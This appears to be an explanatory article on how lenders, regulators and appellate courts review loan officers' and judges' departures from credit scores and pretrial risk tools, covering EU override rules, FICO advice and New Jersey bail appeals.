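# How loan officers and judges are held to account for departing from algorithmic risk scores

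## What it means to depart from a score

Lenders use statistical scores to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and criminal courts use them to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will return to court and avoid a new arrest. In many of these settings, a person makes the final decision. A loan officer may approve an applicant whom the scoring system would reject, and a judge may jail a defendant whom local guidelines recommend releasing. Lenders call such a decision an override. The broader term "departure" covers any human decision, in a bank or a court, that differs from the action attached to the score. Employers, bank regulators, appellate courts and voters hold people to account for departures in different ways, and loan officers and judges may decide differently because they expect this.

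### How a credit scorecard works

A credit scorecard is a table of points that add up to an applicant's score. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, explains how scorecards are built. The chapter's text dates from March 2007. A modeller takes a sample of past accounts, sorts them into good and bad, and looks for facts that separate the two groups. The sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. For ordinary (prime) borrowers, "bad" usually means a payment 90 days or more overdue, a write-off or a similar failure. The modeller then assigns points to each possible answer to questions about home ownership, years in the job, existing debts and so on, with different points for owning a home and renting. FICO scores, the best-known American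 example, run from 300 to 850 in their classic version, with higher scores meaning lower risk.

On its own, a score mostly ranks people. To read it as a probability, the lender needs an odds chart, which gives the share of borrowers at each score whose accounts went bad. These charts do not transfer reliably from one lender to the next. In the FDIC's example, a credit bureau's chart predicts that one account in 20 will go bad at a given score, but five in 20 of the bank's accounts do. The score may still rank borrowers correctly, but the bank has to recalibrate the probabilities.

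The lender then chooses a cut-off, the score below which it refuses credit. A lower cut-off brings in more customers and more losses, so management has to decide how much more it is willing to lose to gain those customers. Some banks set a band of scores instead of a single cut-off and send everyone inside it to a human reviewer.

### How a pretrial points tool works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) applies the same idea to people awaiting trial. Judges consult it shortly after an arrest, when they decide whether to release a defendant and on what conditions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports the tool, publishes the full points tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The tool uses nine factors with whole-number weights to make three separate predictions: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. According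 to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the tool's designers derived the weights from regressions on 750,000 observations.

In this invented example, a 30-year-old man is arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. A dash in the table means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

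| Factor | His answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 30 | – | 0 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
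| Missed court earlier than that | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | **4** | **5** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | | **4 out of 6** | **4 out of 6** | **No flag** |

(For failure to appear and for violent arrest, the tool gives a single point for any prior conviction, whether misdemeanour or felony. Age enters the violence column only when a person of 20 or younger faces a violent charge.)

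A conversion table turns the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The third total produces a "violence flag" at four points or more. If the same man had been 22, his new-arrest total would have risen from 5 to 7 and his score from 4 to 5, with no change in his conduct. The tool's prediction is also narrower than the word "safety" suggests. A new arrest counts even if the police only issue a citation or the person is never convicted.

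Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand and requires them to report the three results separately, alongside the person's answer on every factor, so a judge can see why a score is high. The scores also correspond to observed frequencies. According to a flyer from the same organisation on Fresno County's website, the success rate is 89 percent for people who score 1 on failure to appear.

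### Prediction, recommendation and decision

A recommendation specifies an action, while a credit score of 640 or a PSA result of 4 does not. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the recommendation as a normative step from prediction to action, and points out that many different recommendations can fit the same prediction.

Suppose an applicant scores 640, and the bank's odds chart shows that one in 20 borrowers at that score defaults. If the cut-off is 660, the recommendation is to decline. If the bank decides to grow and lowers the cut-off to 620, the recommendation becomes to approve. The recommendation changes because the bank is willing to accept more losses, while the applicant's finances, her score and the estimated default rate stay the same.

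Courts make the same kind of choice through local policy. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* tells each jurisdiction to write a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches scores to conditions of release, before it starts using the tool. One county could match the shoplifting defendant's two 4s to release with court reminders, and its neighbour could match them to regular supervision. Kentucky is an unusually clear example of policy changing while the calculation of risk stayed the same. Its judges already had a risk level for each defendant when, in June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright finds that the recommendation changed judges' decisions.

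The distinction matters for accountability because a person who departs from a score may still accept the statistics behind it. A loan officer can agree that an applicant has a one-in-20 chance of default and still think the loan worth making. She then disagrees with the managers who set the cut-off, so it is inaccurate to say she is "ignoring the algorithm".

### Lenient and strict departures

A departure is lenient when a loan officer or judge approves or releases someone against the recommendation. For example, the loan officer at the bank with a cut-off of 660 lends to the applicant who scored 640, or a judge releases a defendant whose scores of 6 and 6 call for detention under the county's guidelines. A departure is strict when they decline or detain someone against the recommendation. An underwriter might decline an applicant who scored 700 after learning that his employer is about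 to close, or a judge might jail the shoplifting defendant although the guidelines recommend release.

The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) defines approving a loan applicant who scores below the cut-off as a low-side override, and refusing one who scores above it as a high-side override. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cut-off whom staff approve, and the high-side rate is the share above it whom they decline. If 900 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off, and staff decline 18 of them and approve 12 of the 100 below it, the high-side rate is 2 percent, the low-side rate is 12 percent and the overall override rate is 3 percent. A bank that tracked only the overall rate would miss how often its staff approved applicants below the cut-off.

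The FDIC also sorts overrides by the reason for them. An informational override is based on a fact the scoring process left out. A policy override follows a special rule management has set for some type of application. An intuitional override is based on judgment alone.

Much of what people bring to informational and intuitional overrides is soft information, which they learn from an interview or from knowing someone and which is hard to record as data. A pretrial officer in Virginia gave the researcher Sarah Riley an example. When a defendant says he has been off drugs for "a while", the officer may picture two or three years and the defendant may mean three days, so the officer needs to ask a skillful follow-up question to find out. Knowing someone can also bias a person's judgment. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warns in *Lending and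 Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) that a loan officer close to a struggling borrower may become too optimistic about the borrower's recovery plans.

### Exceptions and altered inputs

Departures are easy to confuse with policy exceptions. The FDIC defines an exception as a condition in an approved loan that violates the bank's lending policy or underwriting guidelines. The OCC's examples include loans that are too large for the borrower's income or the value of the collateral. Usage varies, however. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), an article by a compliance vendor, treats every override as a type of exception.

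It is still useful to distinguish departing from a score from making an exception to policy, because a decision can do one without the other. Suppose an applicant scores 720 and the system recommends approval on the score alone. Approving a loan that exceeds the bank's limit on collateral value is then an exception to policy but not a departure from the score. If a written rule requires staff to refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy, an underwriter who refuses a high scorer for that reason overrides the score while following the policy.

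An officer can also change the inputs to the score. A pretrial officer told Riley that when a defendant is close to the line between two recommendations, he changes the entries for employment and drug history "to see where it falls". He sometimes keeps the change if he thinks it is legitimate. The final decision may then match the recommendation because he has changed the recommendation, and any count of departures will record the case as compliance.

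Some of this latitude comes from vague definitions, and officers can exercise it without meaning to. Two officers in the same Virginia agency gave Riley different thresholds for counting a defendant as employed, 20 hours a week and 30 hours a week.

### Who may depart

In consumer lending, software often decides the easy cases. The OCC describes four results that an automated system can produce: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The last two generally go to a member of staff, and it is mainly in these cases that a person can depart from the software's result. That person may be the loan officer who deals with the customer or an underwriter who works from the file. Banks give the authority to decide to individuals, to two or more people jointly, or to a committee, and the OCC does not recommend one arrangement over the others. Individual authority is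 fast and makes it clear who answers for the loan, but it exposes the bank to one person's poor judgment. A committee pools its members' knowledge but can make it less clear who is responsible.

The judge makes the final decision in court, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research states that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion. But pretrial officers, who interview defendants, enter the data and write the report that the judge reads, are often in a position to depart from the score before the judge is. Riley (2024) studied these officers in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewing 74 people, 26 of them across 11 states and 48 in Virginia, and visiting eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and watch bail hearings.

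Virginia's own points tool assigns a risk level, and a grid called the Praxis combines that level with the type of charge to generate a recommendation. The officer may then enter a different staff recommendation, with a short written justification. All this happens before the hearing and out of public view. A judge who appears to follow the pretrial recommendation may therefore be following the officer's departure from the Praxis, and a study that looks only at judges will miss that.

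The officers gave Riley different reasons for overriding the tool. One recommended detention for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, a harm to the defendant that the tool does not try to predict. Others worried about blame. One officer routinely recommended against bond in rape cases, whatever the tool advised, so that a later crime could not be traced back to his office: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." Another agency, after uncomfortable exchanges with prosecutors, began printing a disclaimer on every report stating that the recommendation was automatic and reflected nobody's professional opinion. Some officers thought that no one should override the tool.

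Riley sorts these behaviours by whether rules govern them (formality), whether they leave a record (traceability), who can see them (observability), and whether they break an explicit rule (enforceability). For example, a justified override in Virginia's case system is formal and leaves a record, while a changed answer about employment is informal and hard for a judge to notice. Interviews of this kind are good evidence of how and why officers depart from scores, but they cannot establish how often, and the officers who agreed to talk may not be typical.

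### Accountability for outcomes and for process

A supervisor can assess a departure in two ways. Under outcome accountability, the decision-maker answers for how the case turned out, meaning whether the borrower repaid or the defendant came back to court. The officer who feared he would be blamed for a release was thinking about this kind. Under process accountability, the decision-maker answers for how he or she reached and explained the decision. Virginia's written justification is an example, as are the reason codes that FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* recommends for every override.

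Outcome accountability and process accountability can lead to opposite judgments of the same loan decision. If the estimated default risk of one in 20 is right, about one in 20 carefully reasoned approvals at that score will end in default. A supervisor who looks only at results will fault the officer for those loans and credit a careless officer whose borrower happened to pay. Process accountability avoids that error, but it may reward people for writing a persuasive paragraph after they have made up their minds.

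### How common departures are

Departures from a score are not rare. Virginia's guidelines allow pretrial officers to override up to 15 percent of the tool's recommendations. That figure is a ceiling, not a measured rate, but the state would have had little reason to set it that high if it expected overrides to be rare. Riley found that officers could also disagree without using up that allowance, by arguing against a recommendation in their written remarks without logging an override. Albright estimates that Kentucky judges used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the 2011 policy, so the score played no part in roughly a fifth. Bank regulators also expect some deviation from the rules. The FDIC tells examiners to follow up when a bank reports almost no policy exceptions, because the policy may be too vague for anyone to breach.

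## How lenders review overrides by loan officers

A lender can review an override when the loan officer proposes it, and again months or years later, once the lender knows whether the borrower repaid. Banks in the European Union must by law do both reviews if they use their own risk models to calculate their capital requirements. In the United States, federal guidance on models leaves most of the details to each bank. FICO, which sells credit scores, also publishes advice on reviewing overrides, but the law doesn't require lenders to follow it.

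### What EU law requires

Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation applies to banks with permission to use the internal ratings-based approach. These banks grade borrowers by their estimated probability of default, then use the estimates to calculate how much capital to hold against losses. A better grade generally means less capital, so the bank itself can gain from an override that improves a borrower's grade.

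The article requires a bank to document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the grading process, and who may approve an override. The bank must record each override and the staff responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans perform, including by responsible person.

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and decides whether they may use internal models. Its *Guide to Internal Models* (ECB, 2026) explains how it interprets the regulation. The guide does not add to the law, and banks may comply in ways other than those it describes. But they have a strong reason to take the guide seriously, because they need the ECB's permission to use their models.

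The ECB uses "override" more narrowly than American lenders do, to mean a discretionary change to a borrower's grade or to the information or intermediate results that produce it. Suppose a bank lends only to companies in grade 5 or better, and its model puts an applicant in grade 6. A loan officer who argues that the company belongs in grade 5 is asking for an override. If she accepts grade 6 but asks the bank to lend anyway, she is asking for an exception to its lending policy. The ECB does not count that as an override, but it still expects the bank to document the decision and assess how such loans perform. Both requests are lenient departures, so a bank that reviewed only changed grades would miss the second kind.

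These rules matter most for loans to businesses. The ECB expects fewer overrides in retail lending, which covers households and some small firms, because banks process retail information in a standard way that leaves little room for discretion. The regulation still requires staff to complement a statistical model's results with their own judgement, especially about information the model leaves out. The ECB adds that a bank should rely more on a model that is based on more data.

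### Proposing and approving an override

In this invented example, a furniture maker asks a euro-area bank for a loan of €2 million. The bank's model puts the company in grade 6, where 4 percent of borrowers default within a year. The bank lends to companies in grade 5 or better, and the default rate in grade 5 is 2 percent. The loan officer knows the company has just signed a five-year contract with a hotel chain. The contract does not appear in last year's accounts, so she proposes moving the company to grade 5.

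She first needs a reason that the bank's policy accepts. The ECB wants the policy to list every acceptable reason clearly, and to allow overrides only when they are based on information about creditworthiness that the model does not capture well. The hotel contract could qualify, but a wish to win more customers in the furniture trade would not, because it is unrelated to whether this company will repay.

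The European Banking Authority writes common rules and guidelines for EU banks. In its 2017 guidelines on estimating default and loss, it asks banks to give staff a predefined list of justifications for overrides wherever possible. FICO advises lenders to eliminate vague reason codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". With a specific code such as "new long-term contract", a bank can later find every override made for that reason and check how those borrowers performed.

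The officer also has to keep the change within a limit, which banks usually measure in notches. One notch is one grade. The ECB expects a bank's policy to set a maximum and to restrict upgrades more tightly than downgrades. Under the EBA's guidelines, banks should limit how far staff can lower the estimated risk but not how far they can raise it. If the bank allows an upgrade of one notch, the officer can move the furniture maker from 6 to 5 but not to 4. A colleague with bad news about the company could move it from 6 to 9.

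A loan officer has to document a downgrade, but she can lower a borrower's grade much further than she can raise it. This difference protects the bank's capital, since an unjustified upgrade leaves the bank with too little capital for the risk it has taken. It gives less protection to a borrower whose grade an officer lowers for a poor reason.

Some limits depend on the reason for the override. Suppose the furniture maker had a parent company, and the officer wanted to improve the furniture maker's grade because the parent would support it in trouble. The ECB says that an override based only on such support should not give the company a lower estimated default rate than its parent's. If the parent's rate is 3 percent, the officer cannot use the parent's support to justify moving the furniture maker to the 2 percent grade.

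An override can also change who may approve the loan. The ECB suggests that banks may tie approval authority to estimated risk, and that someone more senior should typically decide when the expected loss is high enough. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the amount outstanding and by the share of that amount the bank would lose. If the bank would lose 40 percent of the €2 million in a default, the expected loss is €32,000 in grade 6 and €16,000 in grade 5. An officer who may approve loans with an expected loss of up to €20,000 could therefore approve this one only after the override to grade 5.

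This is why independent approval matters. For loans to companies, governments and financial institutions, Article 173 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the Capital Requirements Regulation, requires the grade to be completed or approved by an independent party that does not benefit directly from the decision to lend. In the example, the officer could gather the evidence and propose the override, but someone in a separate credit department would have to approve the new grade. The requirement does not cover retail loans, though banks still have to name the staff responsible for overriding those grades.

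### What goes into the log

A later reviewer has to be able to reconstruct the decision from the override log. The ECB expects a bank to keep the information from each phase of the rating process, including any interim grades, and to record the reason for each override. Larger changes call for more detail. The EBA also wants the record to include the date, the size of the change and the names of the people who made and approved it.

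For the furniture maker, an adequate entry would show the original grade of 6, the final grade of 5, the hotel contract as the reason, and both signatures. It should also attach or identify the contract. If the hotel chain cancels six months later, the reviewer can then check whether the officer overlooked a cancellation clause or made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. If the log showed only the final grade, the reviewer could hold the officer accountable for the outcome but would learn little about how she reached her decision.

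Even a complete override log doesn't record every use of discretion. Many models for rating businesses include questions that call for judgement, such as how well a company's managers run it. The ECB treats the answers as ordinary inputs, not overrides. A loan officer who wants a company to get a better grade could therefore rate its managers generously, and the log would show no override, as with the Virginia pretrial officer's altered entries.

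European supervisors try to reduce this problem by asking banks to make sure that staff apply the same standards. The EBA asks for clear criteria for such questions and consistent answers from everyone who uses the model. Where grading relies mainly on judgement, the ECB expects the bank to have different analysts independently regrade a representative sample of borrowers. If one officer's borrowers regularly receive worse grades the second time, the bank has found a pattern that her override rate would not show.

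### Counting overrides

The EBA tells banks to set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and to act when staff exceed it, but it does not give a percentage. It also tells banks to measure the rate separately for each calibration segment, meaning a group of borrowers whose default rates the bank estimates together.

The overall override rate can hide a problem in one segment. Suppose staff grade 500 companies with the same model and override 40 of the grades, a rate of 8 percent. If 18 of those overrides are among 60 manufacturers, the rate is 30 percent for manufacturers and only 5 percent for the other 440 companies. A bank that applied a 10 percent limit only to the overall rate would miss the high rate among manufacturers.

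The ECB says that too many overrides may be a strong sign of weakness in the model, and tells banks to decide in advance what number or pattern of overrides would justify changing it. It also asks banks to sort overrides by cause. If most of the 18 manufacturers had signed new contracts that their accounts did not yet show, the bank could add a question about recent contracts to the model, so that officers no longer had to supply this information case by case. The ECB suggests doing the same for support from a parent company if staff often use it to justify overrides.

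FICO interprets rising override rates in a similar way. If overrides become more common, underwriters may be losing confidence in the score, and the lender may need to rebuild it.

### Comparing the loans later

European banks must eventually compare overridden grades with what happened to the borrowers. The ECB considers it particularly useful to measure performance before and after overrides. To do this, the bank ranks the same borrowers by the model's original grades and again by the final grades, then checks which ranking better separates those who defaulted from those who did not.

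The EBA also asks whether overrides make the estimated risks less accurate, because overrides can rank borrowers correctly and still misstate their risk. Suppose loan officers move 400 companies from grade 6, where the expected default rate is 4 percent, to grade 5, where it is 2 percent. If 16 of the companies default within a year, the rate is 4 percent and the model's grade was correct. If 8 default, the rate is 2 percent and the officers' grade was correct. If 10 default, the rate is 2.5 percent, so the companies are safer than the usual grade 6 borrower but the bank is still underestimating their risk. A few more or fewer defaults would change the conclusion, which is a bigger problem when the bank evaluates one officer with a small number of overrides.

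The ECB tells a bank to review its policy and tighten the criteria if overrides fail to make grades consistently more accurate. The EBA tells banks to ensure that staff apply overrides correctly if the overrides significantly weaken the model's predictions. Both responses concern the bank's procedures, and neither document directs a bank to penalise an officer whose overridden loans go bad, even though Article 172(3) requires banks to examine each person's results.

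FICO offers a simpler test for consumer lenders. Accounts approved below the cut-off should perform no worse than accounts just above it. Suppose a lender's cut-off is 660, and 4 percent of borrowers who score between 660 and 679 default. If officers approve applicants who score around 640 and 5 percent of them default, the officers fail the test.

Officers could fail FICO's test even if they are good at choosing borrowers. Suppose the lender expects 6 percent of all applicants who score 640 to default, and 5 percent of those the officers approved do. This suggests that the officers identified safer people within that group. But the lender set its cutoff at 660 because it did not want to take on much more risk than it finds at that score, so it may reasonably decide that the officers' judgement is not good enough to justify the loans. FICO's test measures whether overrides meet the lender's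 standard for risk, so a lender that wants to learn whether officers have useful information missing from the score would need to compare the default rate with the one the score predicted.

Strict overrides are harder to assess because an applicant who receives no loan cannot default on it. FICO suggests that a lender with many of these "high-side" overrides approve a small portion of the applicants its underwriters want to reject and track whether they repay. If they repay as well as other borrowers with similar scores, the underwriters have probably been turning away good customers.

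Banks can more easily check a strict override, one that lowers a company's grade, when the company already has a loan. EU rules require banks to review business grades at least once a year. If an officer lowers a grade, the existing loan usually remains on the books, so the bank can see whether the company defaults. Banks mainly lack outcomes for applicants they refused.

### When one officer overrides often

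FICO advises lenders to find out why an underwriter overrides scores frequently. It suggests that the underwriter may misunderstand how scores work or be relying on information the score leaves out, or that the score may have deteriorated. A manager who assumed a lack of discipline could therefore correct the wrong problem. Training would help an underwriter who misunderstands scores, but it would not fix a score that no longer predicts well.

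The log can help the manager tell these explanations apart. Suppose one officer overrides 20 percent of grades and her colleagues override 5 percent. If she handles most of the bank's manufacturers, and her colleagues also often override the model when they grade manufacturers, the model is the more likely cause. If colleagues with similar borrowers rarely override it, the manager has more reason to look closely at her decisions. He could ask another analyst to grade some of her borrowers without seeing her conclusions, then compare both sets of grades with later defaults.

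An officer's reasons for overriding scores matter as well as her results. If she repeatedly cites a borrower's good character, she may be using valuable knowledge built up over years or, as the OCC warns, may be too close to the borrower to see a problem. Reviewers who ask for specific evidence, such as a contract or a record of past payments, have something to check before any loan defaults.

### US guidance on models

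On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in 2011, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. Supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

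The agencies expect their guidance on model risk management to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) repeats that expectation, although it applies to every institution the FDIC supervises. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that uses unusually many models or unusually complex ones.

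The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A credit scorecard appears to fit that definition, but a fixed rule to refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy does not, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules not based on such theory. They also exclude generative and agentic AI systems, which they describe as novel and rapidly evolving, and leave banks to choose suitable controls for them.

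The guidance recommends comparing a model's estimates with real outcomes, defining who is responsible for what, and learning from the people who use the model. It also warns that a sound model can create high risk if staff misuse it. A bank could reasonably decide from these general principles that it should track overrides, but it would have to choose its own method, because the guidance does not tell banks to log individual overrides, cap their number or compare results by officer.

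The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. The replacement guidance for national banks covers models in general rather than credit scores specifically.

FICO tells lenders that regulators will require them to document and monitor overrides carefully, though the 2026 model guidance contains no such requirement. The advice may still help a lender prepare for an examination. FICO expects examiners to ask when the lender allows overrides, who can approve them, how many its staff make each month, and how it decides that they are appropriate. The FDIC's examination manual, unlike the model guidance, covers overrides directly.

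### Credit losses and discrimination

Regulators have two reasons to distrust overrides. Officers may approve loans that are too risky, and they may favour some groups of applicants over others. A good repayment record can ease the first concern, but officers with such a record may still be favouring some groups.

Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant have both held accounts at a bank for ten years, and both score 640 against a cut-off of 660. The loan officer approves the white applicant, citing the long relationship, but refuses the Black applicant without considering it. If the white borrower repays, the override looks successful in a report on credit losses. But the officer has treated similar applicants differently because of race, which lawyers call disparate treatment.

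To find cases where a white applicant received an override and a similar non-white applicant did not, a reviewer could take the reason for each approval below the cut-off and look for refused applicants to whom it also applied. The reviewer would need the files of people who received no override, because a log of approved overrides leaves them out. Decisions to decline applicants who score above the cut-off need a similar check. If an officer declines a high-scoring applicant because of a recent change of job, the reviewer should check whether the officer approved others who had also just changed jobs. The US Justice Department's 1999 case against Deposit Guaranty National Bank arose from concern that overrides could lead to discrimination.

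Disparate impact occurs when a rule or practice that doesn't mention race or another protected characteristic still disadvantages a group. FICO recommends that lenders look for it among high-side overrides. The score itself can also have a disparate impact, so removing human discretion does not guarantee equal results.

*The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, by Collins, Harvey and Nigro, shows how much the choice of score can matter. They examined 2,266 applications to one lender for unsecured home improvement loans in 1996, comparing applicants with incomes below the local median with those at or above it. The lender used both a credit bureau score and its own custom score. They calculated what would have happened if it had followed either score strictly while still refusing 41.7 percent of applicants overall.

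| How the lender decides | Gap in refusal rates between lower-income and higher-income applicants |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score alone | 11.4 percentage points |
| Actual decisions | 23.5 percentage points |
| Custom score alone | 30.8 percentage points |

Strictly following the custom score would have widened the gap, while strictly following the bureau score would have cut it by about half. A regulator who focused only on overrides would have missed the effect of which score the lender used.

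The study does not show the effect of overrides alone, because the actual decisions reflected two scores as well as human review. It compares income groups, not racial groups. Collins and colleagues had no repayment data, so they could not tell whether the custom score refused more lower-income applicants because it predicted default better. The results are a reason to test a score and its overrides separately before deciding which causes a difference in approvals.

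### Pay and discipline

Lenders can also hold officers to account through their pay. In the United States, Regulation Z allows, but does not require, lenders to base mortgage loan officers' pay on the long-term performance of their loans. This form of outcome accountability can reward an officer whose borrowers keep paying for years, whereas a simple commission rewards her as soon as the loan closes.

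Pay based on how an officer's loans perform would reflect only some of the effects of her overrides. If she approves someone below the cut-off who then defaults, the loan counts against her, but if she refuses someone above it who would have repaid, there is no loan to count. The lender would have to review her refusals separately to notice that mistake.

There is no public evidence of how banks usually discipline officers for overrides. The European rules require banks to keep records by name and analyse each person's results, but not to publish the analysis or say what they did about it. An officer with poor results might receive training, lose some of her approval authority, earn a smaller bonus or face no consequence. Banks normally keep these decisions in their internal files.

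## How statutes and appellate courts treat judges who depart

Banks usually review overrides internally. When a judge departs from a recommendation, a higher court may review the decision and publish its reasons, but only if the law allows an appeal. Virginia, Kentucky and New Jersey differ widely in what they require of a judge who departs. Appellate courts have also faulted judges for relying too heavily on a score or recommendation, so a judge who follows one may still be criticized.

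### Virginia: reasons that no one can appeal

Virginia uses points to guide sentences as well as bail. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in a worksheet that assigns points for the crime and the person's record, and the total leads to a recommended sentence range. For some people convicted of nonviolent crimes such as theft or fraud, another worksheet estimates the risk of a new offence, and the guidelines recommend an alternative to jail or prison if the score is low. These guidelines are separate from the Praxis, the bail grid that Riley studied.

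Section 19.2-298.01 of the Code of Virginia requires judges to consider the worksheets and to file a written explanation when they sentence someone above or below the guidelines. But the same section bars appellate courts from reviewing a judge's failure to do either.

Suppose the guidelines recommend one to three years in prison and the judge imposes six. The defendant cannot win an appeal by showing that the judge misread the worksheet or explained the departure poorly. He could still appeal on other grounds, for example that six years exceeds the legal maximum for the crime. The judge's explanation is still useful to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, which collects the worksheets and reports how often judges depart and why.

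### Kentucky: a few words by telephone

Kentucky's House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It followed a decade of significant growth in the number of people incarcerated in the state. The law also required judges and pretrial officers to discuss a defendant's risk level, which had previously been optional.

Within 24 hours of a defendant being booked into jail, the officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. A judge who wanted to set money bail against the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but according to Albright, a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

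A reason as short as "flight risk" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. Kentucky's tool already took the risk of a missed court date into account, so a judge who gives that reason disagrees with the tool without explaining why. If she had said that the defendant had a one-way ticket out of the state for Friday, a reviewer could have asked for evidence of the ticket.

Kentucky also required reasons only from judges who were stricter than the recommendation. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so a judge who released one of them without money bail was not departing from a recommendation.

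The recommendation led judges to set money bail less often, but they were still often stricter than it advised. *Arguing the Algorithm* (Adler, Picard and Flood, 2020) cites research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. They found that the median Kentucky judge released only 37 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. They also found that Virginia judges often rejected recommendations to divert people from prison or jail.

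### New Jersey: a written explanation and an appeal

New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act, in force since January 1, 2017, requires more of judges than Virginia's or Kentucky's law does. It presumes release before trial for most defendants. To detain someone, a prosecutor must file a motion and prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect against flight, danger to others or interference with the case. Detention is presumed only when the charge is murder or a crime that carries a life sentence.

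A New Jersey judge must consider the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and the recommendation that comes with it. The judge does not have to follow the recommendation, but must give written reasons for departing from it in either direction. Under section 2A:162-23 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021), a judge whose order is contrary to the recommendation must give an explanation "in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release". That wording fits lenient departures. A judge who detains someone against a recommendation to release issues no such document, but a separate section requires written findings and reasons for every detention order.

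Strict departures from risk scores are easier to appeal than lenient ones. A detained defendant can appeal as of right, and the court must hear the case quickly. A prosecutor who objects to a release needs the appellate court's permission to challenge it before trial.

The recommendations come from a grid called the Decision Making Framework, which the state's Supreme Court approved. The framework starts with the PSA scores but depends heavily on the current charge. As of 2018, anyone accused of first-degree robbery, carjacking, sexual assault, manslaughter or escape received a recommendation against release, even with the lowest possible scores.

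Three New Jersey decisions from the law's first 16 months show how appellate courts handled this. The Appellate Division, the state's intermediate court, decided *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017). The New Jersey Supreme Court decided *State v. S.N.* (2018) and *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which also decided the appeal of Hassan Travis. Mercedes has two rows in the table because he faced two sets of charges.

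| Defendant | Missed-court score | New-arrest score | Recommendation | Trial judge's order | Final result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C.W. | 1 | 2 | Against release | Release | Sent back for a new decision |
| S.N. | 1 | 1 | Against release | Detention | Detention overturned |
| Travis | 1 | 1 | Against release | Detention | Dismissed after a guilty plea |
| Mercedes (shooting) | 4 | 4, with violence flag | Against release | Release | Sent back for a new decision |
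| Mercedes (drugs) | 5 | 6 | Against release | Release | Sent back for a new decision |

The standard of review for all these detention decisions was abuse of discretion, but the Supreme Court never applied it in Travis's case because his guilty plea had made his appeal moot.

### Abuse of discretion and de novo review

A standard of review tells appellate judges how much weight to give the trial judge's view. In an invented case, a woman charged with burglary scores 5 for risk of missing court and 4 for risk of a new arrest, and pretrial staff recommend against release. The judge releases her on the condition that she live with her sister and report every week. He explains that she has worked at the same warehouse for six years and missed her court dates while she was homeless. The prosecutor appeals, and all three appellate judges who read the file would have detained her.

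If the appellate judges review the decision for abuse of discretion, they should uphold the release, because the trial judge considered the relevant facts, relied on nothing improper and reached a conclusion that a reasonable judge could reach. If they review the same departure on the same facts de novo, they decide the question afresh and owe his conclusion no deference, so they order the defendant's detention.

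In *S.N.*, the New Jersey Supreme Court listed four ways a judge can abuse this discretion: relying on an impermissible basis, using irrelevant or inappropriate factors, failing to consider all relevant factors, or making a clear error of judgment. The list does not include disagreeing with a recommendation. New Jersey reserves de novo review for mistakes of law, so the appellate judges would owe no deference if the judge in the burglary case had wrongly believed that the law forbade him to consider old missed court dates.

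In *C.W.*, the New Jersey Appellate Division warned that a reviewing court will generally give no deference to a decision that lacks factual and legal reasons, and that listing the evidence before announcing a result is not enough. A judge who departs from the recommendation and carefully explains why is therefore in a stronger position on appeal than one who follows it and says little.

The choice of standard was open to argument because the statute did not specify one. Most federal appeals courts review detention decisions more independently under the federal law on which New Jersey's was largely based. S.N.'s lawyer asked for the same in New Jersey, arguing that detention takes away more liberty than conditions of release do. There was also a practical argument for more independent review. Appellate courts usually defer to trial judges because those judges have watched the witnesses, but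 many detention hearings have no witnesses, and the appellate judges often read the same papers as the trial judge.

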